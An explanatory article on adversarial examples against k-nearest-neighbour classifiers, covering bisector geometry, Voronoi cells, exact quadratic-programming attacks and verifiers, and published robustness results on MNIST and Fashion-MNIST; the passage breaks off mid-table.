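# Adversarial examples against nearest-neighbour classifiers: how the attacks work and how they are checked

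## How a nearest-neighbour classifier decides, and what it takes to flip its label

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores labelled examples, called training points, and gives a new input the majority label among the k training points closest to it. The stored points serve as the model, so there is essentially no training phase. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described the idea in a 1951 technical report, and people still use it for recommendation, anomaly detection and search.

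An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, but k-NN classifiers have them too. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows an example for a classifier with k = 1 that separates handwritten 4s from handwritten 9s in images of 784 black or white pixels. The classifier correctly labels one test image a 4, but labels it a 9 after 13 pixels are changed. The paper calls the altered image a counterfactual explanation because it is about explaining decisions rather than attacking them, but its method finds the closest input that gets a different label, as an attacker would.

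How close that input is depends on the positions and labels of the training points, k, and the distance measure. Finding adversarial examples for k-NN is therefore a geometry problem, much of which can be drawn in two dimensions.

### The vote and its ties

The classifier computes the distance from the input to every training point, sorts the distances, and takes a vote among the labels of the k nearest points. Distance means straight-line (Euclidean) distance unless stated otherwise.

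Four training points in the plane can show most of what can happen. Class A has a1 = (0, 2) and a2 = (2, −1), and class B has b1 = (2, 2) and b2 = (3, 1). The test point, the correctly classified input that the attacker will change, is z = (0, 0), with true label A. Its distances are 2 to a1, 2.236 to a2, 2.828 to b1 and 3.162 to b2. With k = 1, only a1 votes, so the classifier predicts A. With k = 3, a1, a2 and b1 vote, and A wins two to one.

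The vote itself can tie if k is even, and the damage can be widespread. Barceló and colleagues give the case of k = 2 on a number line where the odd numbers carry one label and the even numbers the other: every input on the line then has a tied vote. For this reason most work on the subject takes k odd, which settles the matter for two classes. (With three classes, a vote among three neighbours can still split one each.)

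Distances can also tie, whatever k is. If two training points with different labels are equally far from the input and only one can be among the k neighbours, something other than distance has to decide which. Barceló and colleagues decide in advance that one of the two classes, the "positive" one, wins whenever some valid choice of neighbours would let it win. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the result depends on the order of the training data, according to the user guide page *Nearest Neighbors*. These ties occupy a vanishingly small part of the input space, but the smallest change that flips the label always ends on one.

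### The attacker, and the size of a change

Attackers are usually assumed to have full access to the model. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, assume the attacker knows the training set, the value of k and the distance measure. They point out that the training set plays the same role in k-NN as the weights do in a neural network, so this corresponds to a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels returned. The white-box assumption suits measuring a classifier's robustness because it rules out any protection that depends on secrecy.

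The attacker may change only the input, at prediction time. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) covers tampering with the training data, a separate problem called data poisoning that is not considered here. The attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than the correct one.

Write δ for the change, so that the altered input is z + δ. Three measures of its size are common:

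- The ℓ1 size adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates.
- The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.

The change δ = (1, 0.5) has ℓ1 size 1.5, ℓ2 size 1.118 and ℓ∞ size 1. For an image, a small ℓ∞ size means that no pixel changes much, though all may change a little. Sitawarin and Wagner concede that none of these sizes necessarily matches what a person would notice.

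The distance a classifier uses to rank neighbours is a separate choice from the one used to measure the size of the attacker's change. A classifier can rank by Euclidean distance while the attacker works under an ℓ∞ limit, and several experiments in the literature use this setup.

The adversarial distance ε* of a test point is the size of the smallest change that flips its label:

ε* = min ‖δ‖ such that the label of z + δ differs from the label of z.

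This quantity has several names. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls it the robustness radius. An older name from learning theory is the sample margin, which Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues use in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* for the distance an instance can travel before it hits the decision boundary. They decided against using it because they considered it hard to compute and numerically unstable, since a small shift in the stored points can change it greatly.

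### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from verifiers

If an attack finds a change δ that flips the label of z, the smallest such change can be no larger than δ, so ε* ≤ ‖δ‖. Any successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on ε*, however crude the method. If the attack fails, it gives no bound on ε*, because a change that the attack did not test may still flip the label.

A verifier proves that no change of size up to some radius r can flip the label. This gives a lower bound, ε* ≥ r, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a perfect attack and a perfect verifier would arrive at the same number, while with imperfect ones ε* lies between the two bounds.

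The gap matters because an attack that finds needlessly large changes, or none at all, makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, re-examined several defences that combine k-NN with a neural network and found that all of them can appear robust under a weaker attack.

For k = 1, the triangle inequality gives a lower bound on how far an input must move before its label can change. When an input moves by r, its distance to any fixed training point changes by at most r. In the example, the nearest A point starts at distance 2 from z and the nearest B point at 2.828. After a move of size r, that A point is at most 2 + r away and every B point is at least 2.828 − r away. A B point therefore cannot become the nearest until 2.828 − r ≤ 2 + r, which means r ≥ 0.414. The guaranteed radius is half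 the gap between the two starting distances. Crammer and colleagues stated this bound for classifiers that keep a small set of representative points, and plain 1-NN is the case that keeps every training point.

*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives a version for more neighbours, in which the set of k nearest neighbours stays the same as long as the move is shorter than half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances. The theorem covers distance measures that vary from place to place and includes a constant for how fast they can vary, which is 1 for Euclidean distance. With k = 3, the example gives half of 3.162 − 2.828, or 0.167. This guarantee is cautious because the set of neighbours can change without changing the result of the vote.

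*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents one much better verifier. It is sound, so it never certifies a point whose label an attacker could flip, and complete, so it certifies every point whose label no attacker could flip.

### Bisectors and Voronoi cells

To get from bounds to the exact value of ε* one needs to know where the label changes. Take two training points p and q. The inputs equally far from both form their bisector. Under Euclidean distance the bisector is flat: a line in the plane, a plane in space, a hyperplane in higher dimensions. It passes through the midpoint of p and q at right angles to the segment that joins them. The algebra is short. Write out the condition that x is at least as close to p as to q, ‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖², and the term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality in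 x:

(p − q) · x ≥ ½(‖p‖² − ‖q‖²).

Nearly every exact method for k-NN relies on that cancellation. It doesn't happen when the classifier ranks neighbours by ℓ1 distance, so the bisectors bend. Barceló and colleagues show that deciding whether a flip exists within a given distance is then NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it.

Bisectors cut the input space into Voronoi cells. A training point's cell is the set of inputs whose nearest neighbour is that point, and under Euclidean distance every cell is convex, as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes. A 1-NN classifier returns the label of the training point whose cell contains the input, so its decision boundary consists of the parts of the cell boundaries that separate cells with different labels.

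The example has four cells. The bisector of a1 and b1 is the vertical line x = 1, and that of a2 and b1 is the horizontal line y = 0.5. The border between the classes runs down x = 1, with the cell of a1 on the left and that of b1 on the right, until it reaches (1, 0.5). From there it runs right along y = 0.5 to (1.5, 0.5), then slopes gently down to the right along the bisector of a2 and b2. Everything above and to the right of this border gets label B. The test point z is below and to the left of the corner at (1, 0.5).

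The flat pieces of boundary between neighbouring cells are called facets. Every facet lies on a bisector, but some bisectors contain no facet. The four points here make six pairs and therefore six bisectors, only five of which contain facets, because the cells of a1 and b2 never touch.

When a classifier uses more than one neighbour, each Voronoi cell is defined by a set of training points instead of a single point. A cell of order k contains all the inputs that share the same k nearest training points. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues define an input as belonging to the cell of a set L of k points if the farthest member of L is no farther from the input than the nearest training point outside L. The same k points vote on every input in a cell, so the label is constant there. Crossing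 a facet replaces one voter with another, which may or may not change the label.

In the example with k = 3, the three nearest of the four points vote, so each cell is the set of inputs that share the same farthest point. At z the farthest point is b2, so a1, a2 and b1 vote and the label is A. If the input moves to where b1 is the farthest, b2 votes in its place and the label is still A. To flip the label, the attacker has to move the input to where a1 or a2 is the farthest, because only then do both B points vote.

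The classifier is therefore a step function, constant on each cell, with jumps at some of the facets. Attacks on neural networks usually rely on the gradient to find the direction in which a small step lowers the correct class's score fastest. But Sitawarin and Wagner observed in 2019 that, in k-NN, the function recording whether a given training point gets a vote has zero gradient wherever the gradient exists. Moving z by 0.1 in any direction leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker can't tell which direction is better. The attacker must either use the geometry directly or replace the classifier with a smoother substitute.

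### The nearest flip in the example

For k = 1, the closest point to z in B territory is the corner at (1, 0.5). Every input in the cell of b1 has x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, so the attacker must move at least 1 to the right and at least 0.5 upwards. The cell of b2 is farther away, because it begins at x = 1.5. The adversarial distance is therefore √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.118. With thousands of training points in hundreds of dimensions, the closest point can't be read off a drawing. Finding it takes quadratic programming, a standard method for minimising a squared length under linear constraints.

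The answer lies where two bisectors meet. Moving z straight to the bisector of a1 and b1 takes a smaller change, of size 1, but leaves the label at A. The move ends at (1, 0), which is only 1.414 from a2 and much farther from b1. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem, that projecting onto a single bisector may land in the wrong cell, and note that the number of intersections one might have to consider grows exponentially.

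At (1, 0.5), a1, a2 and b1 are all 1.803 away, so whether that input counts as flipped depends on the tie rule, and in scikit-learn on the order of the training data. At (1.001, 0.501), b1 is strictly the nearest and the label is B under any rule. Successful changes may therefore approach ε* without ever reaching it. Wang and colleagues count a tie as a flip, while Sitawarin and Wagner, in their 2020 attack, require a small margin, such as 0.00001, to avoid ties. The choice has a negligible effect on the measured size.

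### Why heading for the other class overshoots

The straight-line attack on a 1-NN classifier moves the input towards a training point with a different label until the predicted label flips. It repeats this for every such point and keeps the shortest successful move. Sitawarin and Wagner described this attack in 2019 and called it the "naive attack". For k > 1, they adapted it to move the input towards the average of a tight group of just over k/2 training points that share one wrong label.

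Their other baseline, the mean attack, moves the input straight towards the closest class average and uses a binary search to find how far it must go. It needs only the classifier's labels, so it works against any classifier.

The table shows where each move first flips z's label in the four-point example with k = 1, and how large that move is in each of the three measures.

| Move from z | Where the label flips | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
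|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest corner | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.118 | 1 |
| Towards the mean of class B, (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.166 | 1 |
| Towards b1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| Towards b2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.581 | 1.5 |

In Euclidean distance, the straight-line attack moves the point 26% farther than necessary and the mean attack 4% farther. The mean attack comes this close because b2 happens to pull the average down towards the corner. Under ℓ∞, the first three moves are the same size, because each goes exactly 1 to the right and the upward part adds nothing. So an attack can be optimal in one measure and longer than necessary in another.

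The straight-line attack's error can be far larger than 26%. With only two training points, a = (0, h) with label A and b = (2, h) with label B, and z still at the origin, the bisector is the line x = 1, so a step of size 1 to the right is enough, whatever h is. The straight line from z to b crosses x = 1 at (1, h/2), a distance of √(1 + h²/4) from z. This distance is 5.10 for h = 10 and 50.01 for h = 100, and its ratio to the true distance grows without limit as h grows. The mean attack gives the same figures, since b is the only point in class B. The half-gap lower bound is also loose, guaranteeing a radius of only 0.099 at h = 10. Together, these methods only place ε* between 0.099 and 5.10 at h = 10, when it is exactly 1.

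Moving z straight towards b is inefficient because the attacker only needs z to be closer to b than to a. The shortest way to achieve this is to move z parallel to the line from a to b, at right angles to the bisector. The angle between this direction and the direction from z to b grows as both training points get farther from z.

The two-point calculation above shows that the straight-line attack does not always find the optimal adversarial example when k = 1. Sitawarin and Wagner claimed in 2019 that it does, in time proportional to the number of training points. Wang and colleagues disputed this the same year with a drawing in which the best change lies off every line the attack searches, and the ratio between the attack's change and the best one can be arbitrarily large. By 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner were themselves citing a method from Yang and colleagues as the exact one for k = 1.

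On real data the error is smaller than the worst case allows, but it is not trivial. Wang and colleagues measured it with k = 1 on 100 correctly classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The true adversarial distance averaged 1.491. A straight-line move towards one nearby image of another class averaged 1.851, and the best of ten such moves averaged 1.755, which is 18% above the true distance. The mean attack averaged 4.561, about three times the true distance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, the true distance averaged 1.128, compared with 1.413 for the best of ten straight-line moves and 4.179 for the mean attack. The mean attack probably does badly because the average of thousands of images lies deep inside the other class, while the nearest point that flips the label is usually close to a particular image at the edge of that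 class.

With many neighbours, the mean attack can instead be the stronger of the two. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 experiments on MNIST with k = 75, it cut a k-NN classifier's accuracy from 96% to 6%, while the adapted straight-line attack left it at 78%. Successful changes had an average ℓ2 size of about 8.6 for both attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner attribute the difference in accuracy to how the straight-line attack picks its group of target points.

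## Quadratic programming: the exact answer for one neighbour

For a 1-NN classifier, an attacker can compute the adversarial distance ε* exactly, even with tens of thousands of training points in hundreds of dimensions. Wang and colleagues published the first method for this in 2019. For each training point with a wrong label, the method solves a quadratic program (QP) to find the smallest change that brings the input at least as close to that point as to every training point of the true class. The size of the smallest of these changes is ε*.

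### From distances to linear constraints

Let q be a training point with a wrong label, and let p₁, …, pₘ be all the training points with the true label. The program for q is

minimise ½‖δ‖² such that ‖z + δ − q‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − pᵢ‖² for every i.

Half the squared length has its minimum at the same δ as the length itself, and its derivatives are simpler. The constraints look quadratic, but ‖δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels, just as ‖x‖² did in the formula for the bisector. What remains is linear in δ:

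(q − pᵢ) · δ ≥ cᵢ, where cᵢ = ½(‖z − q‖² − ‖z − pᵢ‖²).

Each constraint puts the changed input on q's side of the bisector of q and pᵢ. The constant cᵢ is positive if z starts out closer to pᵢ, and dividing it by ‖q − pᵢ‖ gives the distance from z to the bisector. With the vectors q − pᵢ as the rows of a matrix A (no relation to class A) and the constants in a vector c, the program becomes

minimise ½‖δ‖² such that Aδ ≥ c.

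In the four-point example, the program for b1 has the rows b1 − a1 = (2, 0) and b1 − a2 = (0, 3), and the constants 2 and 1.5. The change must satisfy 2δ₁ ≥ 2 and 3δ₂ ≥ 1.5, so the point must move at least 1 to the right and at least 0.5 up. The smallest such change is (1, 0.5), where the objective is ½(1 + 0.25) = 0.625.

Each of these programs has a solution, because moving z to q satisfies all the constraints. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1980 that convex quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With n training points there are fewer than n programs, each with fewer than n constraints, so the whole attack also runs in polynomial time. By contrast, the same problem is NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation and for ensembles of decision trees. Computing the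 complete Voronoi diagram would take too long, because the time grows like n to the power d/2 in d dimensions, which is n³⁹² for an image of 784 pixels. A QP solver avoids this because it finds the right meeting point of bisectors without listing every such point.

### Why the other wrong-class points can be left out

The program for q has no constraints for the other wrong-class points, so some inputs that satisfy it may be closer to one of those points than to q and lie outside q's Voronoi cell. This happens with b2 in the example. Its constraints are 3δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 3 and δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 2.5, and the smallest change that satisfies both is (1.214, 0.643), of size 1.374. The resulting input is closer to b1 than to b2, so it lies in b1's cell. The smallest change that reaches b2's cell is (1.5, 0.5), of size 1.581.

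This does no harm, because the attacker doesn't care which wrong-class point is nearest. If q is closer than every true-class point, the nearest training point is either q or another wrong-class point, and the label is wrong either way. Conversely, any input with a wrong label lies in the cell of some wrong-class point and so satisfies the constraints of that point's program. Together, the programs cover every input with a wrong label and, apart from ties, no others. In the example, the two solutions have sizes 1.118 and 1.374, so ε* = 1.118.

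Omitting these constraints also keeps the programs small. Yang and colleagues instead search whole Voronoi cells, which takes n − 1 constraints per cell. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images and ten digits, that is 59,999 constraints, compared with roughly 6,000 when the others are omitted.

The solution always lies on a tie, and Barceló and colleagues show how to proceed when a tie doesn't count as a flip. They first use linear programming to check that some input satisfies every constraint strictly. If one does, they solve the program with ties allowed, then move off the boundary, away from every bisector the solution touches. The check matters when the training data contain the same point twice with different labels. No input is strictly closer to one copy than to the other, yet the program with ties allowed would still return a change.

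### The dual problem

Each program has a companion maximisation problem, its dual, which turns out to be quicker to solve. The dual has one variable λᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, for each true-class point pᵢ. To derive it, combine the objective and the constraints in a single function:

L(δ, λ) = ½‖δ‖² − λ · (Aδ − c).

If δ satisfies the constraints, no entry of Aδ − c is negative, so L(δ, λ) is at most ½‖δ‖². Now minimise L over all δ, whether or not they satisfy the constraints. The gradient with respect to δ is δ − Aᵀλ, which is zero when

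δ = Aᵀλ = λ₁(q − p₁) + … + λₘ(q − pₘ).

Substituting this back leaves a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = λ · c − ½‖Aᵀλ‖².

The dual problem is to maximise D(λ) over non-negative multipliers λ. By construction, D(λ) never exceeds ½‖δ‖² for any δ that satisfies the constraints, so any non-negative multipliers give a lower bound on the size of the change that q requires, which is what a verifier needs. The maximum of D(λ) equals the minimum of ½‖δ‖², provided that q does not coincide with a true-class point.

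The relation δ = Aᵀλ means that the best change is a sum of pushes, each at right angles to one bisector, where λᵢ sets the strength of the push away from the true-class point pᵢ. The multiplier λᵢ can be positive only if the solution lies exactly on the bisector for pᵢ. Otherwise it is zero.

For b1 in the example, Aᵀλ = (2λ₁, 3λ₂), so

D(λ) = 2λ₁ + 1.5λ₂ − ½(4λ₁² + 9λ₂²).

No term in the dual function contains both multipliers, so each can be solved for separately. The function peaks at λ₁ = 2/4 = 1/2 and λ₂ = 1.5/9 = 1/6, which gives δ = ½(2, 0) + ⅙(0, 3) = (1, 0.5), the same change as before. The dual objective is 1 + 0.25 − ½(1 + 0.25) = 0.625. Because this equals the original objective, no smaller change can bring the input as close to b1 as to both A points. The length of δ is √(2 × 0.625), or 1.118.

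### Solving one program quickly

Polynomial time can still be slow. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds on a single program with n = 6,000. An MNIST test image has about 54,000 wrong-class training points, so solving one program for each would take twelve and a half days at that rate.

They solve the dual with greedy coordinate ascent, which changes one multiplier at a time:

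1. Start with every multiplier at zero, so that δ = 0.
2. For each true-class point, compute gᵢ = cᵢ − (q − pᵢ) · δ. This is the gradient of D, and it is also the amount by which the current δ falls short of constraint i.
3. Pick the multiplier with the largest gradient, allowing for the rule that multipliers cannot go negative.
4. Add gᵢ / ‖q − pᵢ‖² to that multiplier, or set it to zero if the result would be negative.
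5. Update δ and the gradient, and repeat until the remaining steps are negligible.

Step 4 puts the changed input on the bisector of q and pᵢ, unless the multiplier stops at zero. The algorithm moves from bisector to bisector and can later reduce a multiplier that it set too high. In the program for b2, the first step sets λ₁ to 0.3 and the second sets λ₂ to 0.44. The second step moves the input past the first bisector, so the third reduces λ₁ to 0.256, and the fourth raises λ₂ to 0.4488. The exact values are 0.2551 and 0.4490. The program for b1 takes only two steps because its two bisectors are at right angles.

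Until the algorithm converges, δ usually violates some constraint, so stopping early gives a valid lower bound for that program but not a successful attack.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *Greedy coordinate descent method on non-negative quadratic programming*, analyse the same kind of problem, written as a minimisation. Choosing the best multiplier looks expensive, since it requires the whole gradient, and computing that from scratch takes on the order of n² operations. But each step changes only one multiplier, so correcting the stored gradient takes on the order of n operations. They also prove that the objective converges to its optimum if the multipliers that are at least as good as the starting point form a closed and bounded set. That condition holds here whenever q differs from every true-class point. On two random problems, with 1,000 and 5,000 variables, the greedy method clearly beat versions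 that choose variables in a fixed cycle or at random. (Their rule picks the variable that improves the objective most, which is slightly different from the largest gradient.)

Greedy selection suits this problem because almost all the multipliers are zero at the solution. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* explains that a greedy method never selects most of the variables that should be zero, so they stay at zero. In 784 dimensions, a solution doesn't normally lie on more than 784 bisectors, and in practice it lies on far fewer. Wang and colleagues examined 100 programs from MNIST and found an average of 50.06 non-zero multipliers out of 7,612.59. They do not explain why the second figure exceeds the roughly 6,000 images per digit in the standard training set. With a tenth of the MNIST training images, their solver was more than 60 times faster than the standard packages SCS, CVXOPT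 and ECOS. Sitawarin and colleagues later used the same solver in their geometric attack.

### Skipping most of the programs

Even with a fast solver, the attacker has 54,000 programs to solve per image. Only the smallest solution counts, so the attacker can skip any program that cannot beat the best change found so far. To bring z closer to q than to pᵢ, the change must be at least as large as the distance to their bisector, cᵢ / ‖q − pᵢ‖. If this distance exceeds the size of the best change so far for even one true-class point pᵢ, the attacker can skip the program for q. This is the dual bound with a single non-zero multiplier, and computing it takes only a few distances. Wang and colleagues test eight true-class points for each q, because testing more takes time and rules out few further programs.

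In the four-point example, suppose the attacker has already solved the program for b1 and found a change of size 1.118. The distance from z to the bisector of a2 and b2 is 2.5/√5, which is also 1.118. Solving the program for b2 cannot give a smaller change, so the attacker can skip it.

Another screening rule shrinks the remaining programs by removing true-class points before the solver starts. If z is already on q's side of the bisector between q and pᵢ, and is farther from that bisector than the length of the change, then the changed input cannot reach the bisector, so λᵢ must be zero. The length of the change isn't known in advance, but it is at most ‖z − q‖, since moving to q always works. With that crude limit, the triangle inequality guarantees that the rule removes every true-class point more than three times as far from z as q is.

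The attacker also sorts the wrong-class points by distance from z and starts with the nearest, because nearer points tend to need smaller changes. This quickly gives a small change to compare the others with. On 100 MNIST test images, sorting cut the average number of programs left after screening from 25.49 to 2.53 per image, and the average time per image from 36.7 to 8.3 seconds when the images were processed one after another. None of these shortcuts affects the answer, because the attacker skips a program only after proving that it cannot give a smaller change.

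### Results for one neighbour

Wang and colleagues also included attacks that solve only some of the programs in their comparison, which used 100 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. QP-1 solves only the program for the nearest wrong-class image, and QP-10 solves those for the ten nearest. The smooth substitute is a gradient attack on a smoothed version of the classifier. The verifier solves no programs and combines the distances to the bisectors into a lower bound on ε*. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the change (for the verifier, the mean lower bound) and the total time for all 100 images, averaged over five runs.

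| Method | MNIST, size | MNIST, seconds | Fashion-MNIST, size | Fashion-MNIST, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier (lower bound) | 1.370 | 101.9 | 1.073 | 100.7 |
| Exact | 1.491 | 177.5 | 1.128 | 130.8 |
| QP-10 | 1.491 | 108.4 | 1.128 | 65.9 |
| QP-1 | 1.530 | 43.7 | 1.142 | 38.3 |
| Smooth substitute | 1.616 | 164.2 | 1.264 | 145.8 |
| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 | 512.2 | 1.413 | 504.3 |
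| Straight line, one | 1.851 | 145.3 | 1.446 | 115.8 |
| Class mean | 4.561 | 41.0 | 4.179 | 39.4 |

QP-10 matches the exact mean to three decimal places on both data sets. This isn't guaranteed, because the best change could belong to the eleventh-nearest image or a later one, but that seems to happen very rarely on these data. QP-1 is only 2.6% above the exact mean on MNIST and 1.2% above it on Fashion-MNIST, and it takes about as little time as the class-mean attack. The smooth substitute is 8% too large on MNIST and 12% too large on Fashion-MNIST, and it takes about as long as the exact method. So with one neighbour there is little reason to use anything but the quadratic programs.

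A sample of 100 images is small, and a mean hides how much individual images differ. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, applied the exact method to 1,000 random test images from each set. They report the share that a 1-NN classifier gets wrong when the attacker may make a change of up to a given ℓ2 size:

| Largest change allowed | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
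|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.5% | 38.1% | 60.6% | 79.0% | 87.9% | 94.3% |

These figures are exact for the images tested, so no better attack could raise them. On MNIST, about half of the correctly classified images flip within 1.5, in line with the mean of 1.491 in the smaller sample. On Fashion-MNIST, more than half of the correctly classified images flip within 1.0, although the mean in the smaller sample was 1.128. A minority of very robust images probably raises the mean.

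### Other measures of the change

The constraints are linear because the classifier ranks neighbours by Euclidean distance. They stay the same if the attacker measures the change differently, and only the objective needs replacing. For ℓ∞, add a variable v that limits the change to every coordinate, and

minimise v such that Aδ ≥ c and −v ≤ δᵢ ≤ v for every coordinate i.

The ℓ1 version gives each coordinate its own limit uᵢ, requires −uᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and minimises the sum of the limits. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions are both linear programs, which standard solvers handle efficiently. For b1 in the example, the ℓ∞ program gives v = 1. Any change that goes 1 to the right and between 0.5 and 1 up achieves this value, so the best change is not always unique. The ℓ1 program gives 1.5, at (1, 0.5). For b2, the values are 1.214 for ℓ∞ and 1.857 for ℓ1, so b1 gives the smallest change in both measures.

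If the classifier itself ranks neighbours by ℓ1 distance, however, the problem is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove that this holds even with k = 1 and a single training point in each class.

The method extends to Mahalanobis distances, which amount to Euclidean distance after a linear transformation of the data, because the quadratic term in δ still cancels. Wang and colleagues (2020) used this to test distances learned from the training data to improve accuracy. One popular learning method, large margin nearest neighbour, had an error of 3.2% on unchanged MNIST images, slightly lower than plain Euclidean distance. With changes of up to 1.0, its error was 99.9%, against 27.4% for Euclidean distance.

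The programs also don't restrict pixels to valid values, so the smallest change could make a pixel darker than black. Pixel limits are linear too, so an attacker who needs a valid image can add them to the constraints. The size of the smallest change is then at least ε*.

Wang and colleagues used the ℓ∞ program to compare 1-NN classifiers with small convolutional neural networks when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. On MNIST, the 1-NN error rose from 3.41% to 27.06%, while the network's rose from 1.07% to 81.68%. On Fashion-MNIST, the 1-NN error rose from 23.47% to 78.25%, and the network's from 9.36% to 81.85%. The 1-NN figures are exact, but the networks' figures under attack are lower bounds. The verifier could not certify any image for the networks, so their true error could be as high as 100%. Wang and colleagues note that 1-NN classifies more complex images badly even without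 an attacker, and they do not conclude that it is the better model.

### Three neighbours, and the QP-greedy heuristic

With k = 3 and two classes, the attacker needs two wrong-class points among the three nearest. One true-class point may therefore stay as close as it likes. The program fixes two wrong-class points, q₁ and q₂, and exempts one true-class point:

minimise ½‖δ‖² such that q₁ and q₂ are both at least as close to z + δ as every true-class point except the exempt one.

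These constraints are linear for the same reason as before, and there are about twice as many. To find ε* exactly, the attacker solves the program for every choice of q₁, q₂ and the exempt point, and keeps the smallest result. For larger odd k, the attacker fixes (k + 1)/2 wrong-class points and exempts (k − 1)/2 true-class points, and there are soon too many combinations to solve.

The four-point example has only two B points, so the only choice is which A point to exempt. Exempting a1 gives the change (0.5, 1), of size 1.118, and exempting a2 gives (1, 0), of size 1. The adversarial distance with three neighbours is therefore 1, slightly less than with one. At (1, 0), a2 is still the nearest of the four points, but b1 and b2 are now as close as a1, so even a tiny further step to the right lets them outvote a2.

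For larger problems, Wang and colleagues use a heuristic called QP-greedy, which tries very few of the combinations:

1. Choose (k + 1)/2 wrong-class points that all have the same label.
2. Solve the program that brings the input at least as close to all of them as to every true-class point, with no exemptions. If it has no solution, go back and choose another group.
3. Choose (k − 1)/2 true-class points whose multipliers in that solution are not zero.
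4. Exempt those points, solve the program again, and return the resulting change.

Step 2 can fail because a true-class point may lie between the wrong-class points. On a number line with wrong-class points at 0 and 2 and a true-class point at 1, the input would have to be below 0.5 and above 1.5 at once. Wang and colleagues suggest building the group from the wrong-class point nearest to z and others close to it.

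In step 3, the attacker considers only true-class points with non-zero multipliers, because exempting any of the others would not change the solution. In the example with k = 3, step 2 gives the change (1.214, 0.643), of size 1.374, and both a1 and a2 have non-zero multipliers. If the attacker exempts a2, step 4 finds the best possible change, of size 1, but exempting a1 instead gives a change of size 1.118. A more thorough version would try every point with a non-zero multiplier, which is practical because there are few of them, but it could still miss the best group of wrong-class points.

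The label requirement in step 1 matters when there are more than two classes. If the wrong-class points near the input had different labels, they would split the vote and the true class might still win. Wang and colleagues (2020) note that without this requirement, the smallest solution over all combinations is only a lower bound on ε*. With it, the change QP-greedy returns flips the label, except possibly when there is a tie, so the size of that change is an upper bound. In the paper's tests on two MNIST digits, QP-greedy found smaller changes on average than the straight-line and class-mean attacks for every odd k up to 9.

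## Region-based attacks and the cost of more neighbours

QP-greedy gives only an upper bound on ε* because it tries few of the possible combinations of neighbours. The region-based attack of Yang and colleagues tries them all. It divides the input space into convex regions of constant label, finds the point closest to z in each region with a wrong label, and keeps the closest of these points. The result is exact for any k, but the number of regions grows so fast with k that the attack is rarely practical beyond k = 1. The same idea works for decision trees and random forests, which also divide the input space into flat-sided regions.

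### Counting the regions

An (s, m)-decomposition divides the input space into s convex polyhedra, each described by at most m linear constraints. A classifier is (s, m)-decomposable if, for some such division, it assigns a single label to each polyhedron.

For k-NN, the polyhedra are the Voronoi cells of order k. Each set of k training points defines one cell, so n training points give at most C(n, k) non-empty cells, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Many of the cells are empty. An input is in a cell if each of the k chosen points is at least as close to it as each of the n − k others, which gives k(n − k) linear constraints per cell.

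The largest training set in the paper's experiments has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. It gives these counts:

| k | Regions, at most | Constraints per region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,007 | 13,006 |
| 3 | 367 billion | 39,012 |
| 5 | 3.1 billion billion | 65,010 |

About half of the regions have the wrong label. Even at an optimistic rate of a thousand quadratic programs per second, attacking a single image with k = 3 would take almost six years. The smallest training set in the experiments has only 483 points, but it still has up to 18.7 million regions for k = 3.

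The attack goes through every choice of neighbours, even though most of the corresponding cells can be empty. On a number line, for example, the three training points nearest to an input are always consecutive, so 100 points have only 98 non-empty cells of order 3, although there are 161,700 ways to choose three points. Yang and colleagues found that most potential regions were also empty for random forests trained on real data, and they left a faster exact search as an open problem.

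They prove that the attack finds the smallest change in time s multiplied by a polynomial in m and the number of features d. This holds for changes measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can search only the regions that have it.

### The four cells of the example

The four-point example has C(4, 3) = 4 cells for k = 3, each with three constraints. In this case none of them is empty:

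| Three nearest points | Label | Closest input to z | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1 | A | contains z | | |
| a1, a2, b2 | A | not needed | | |
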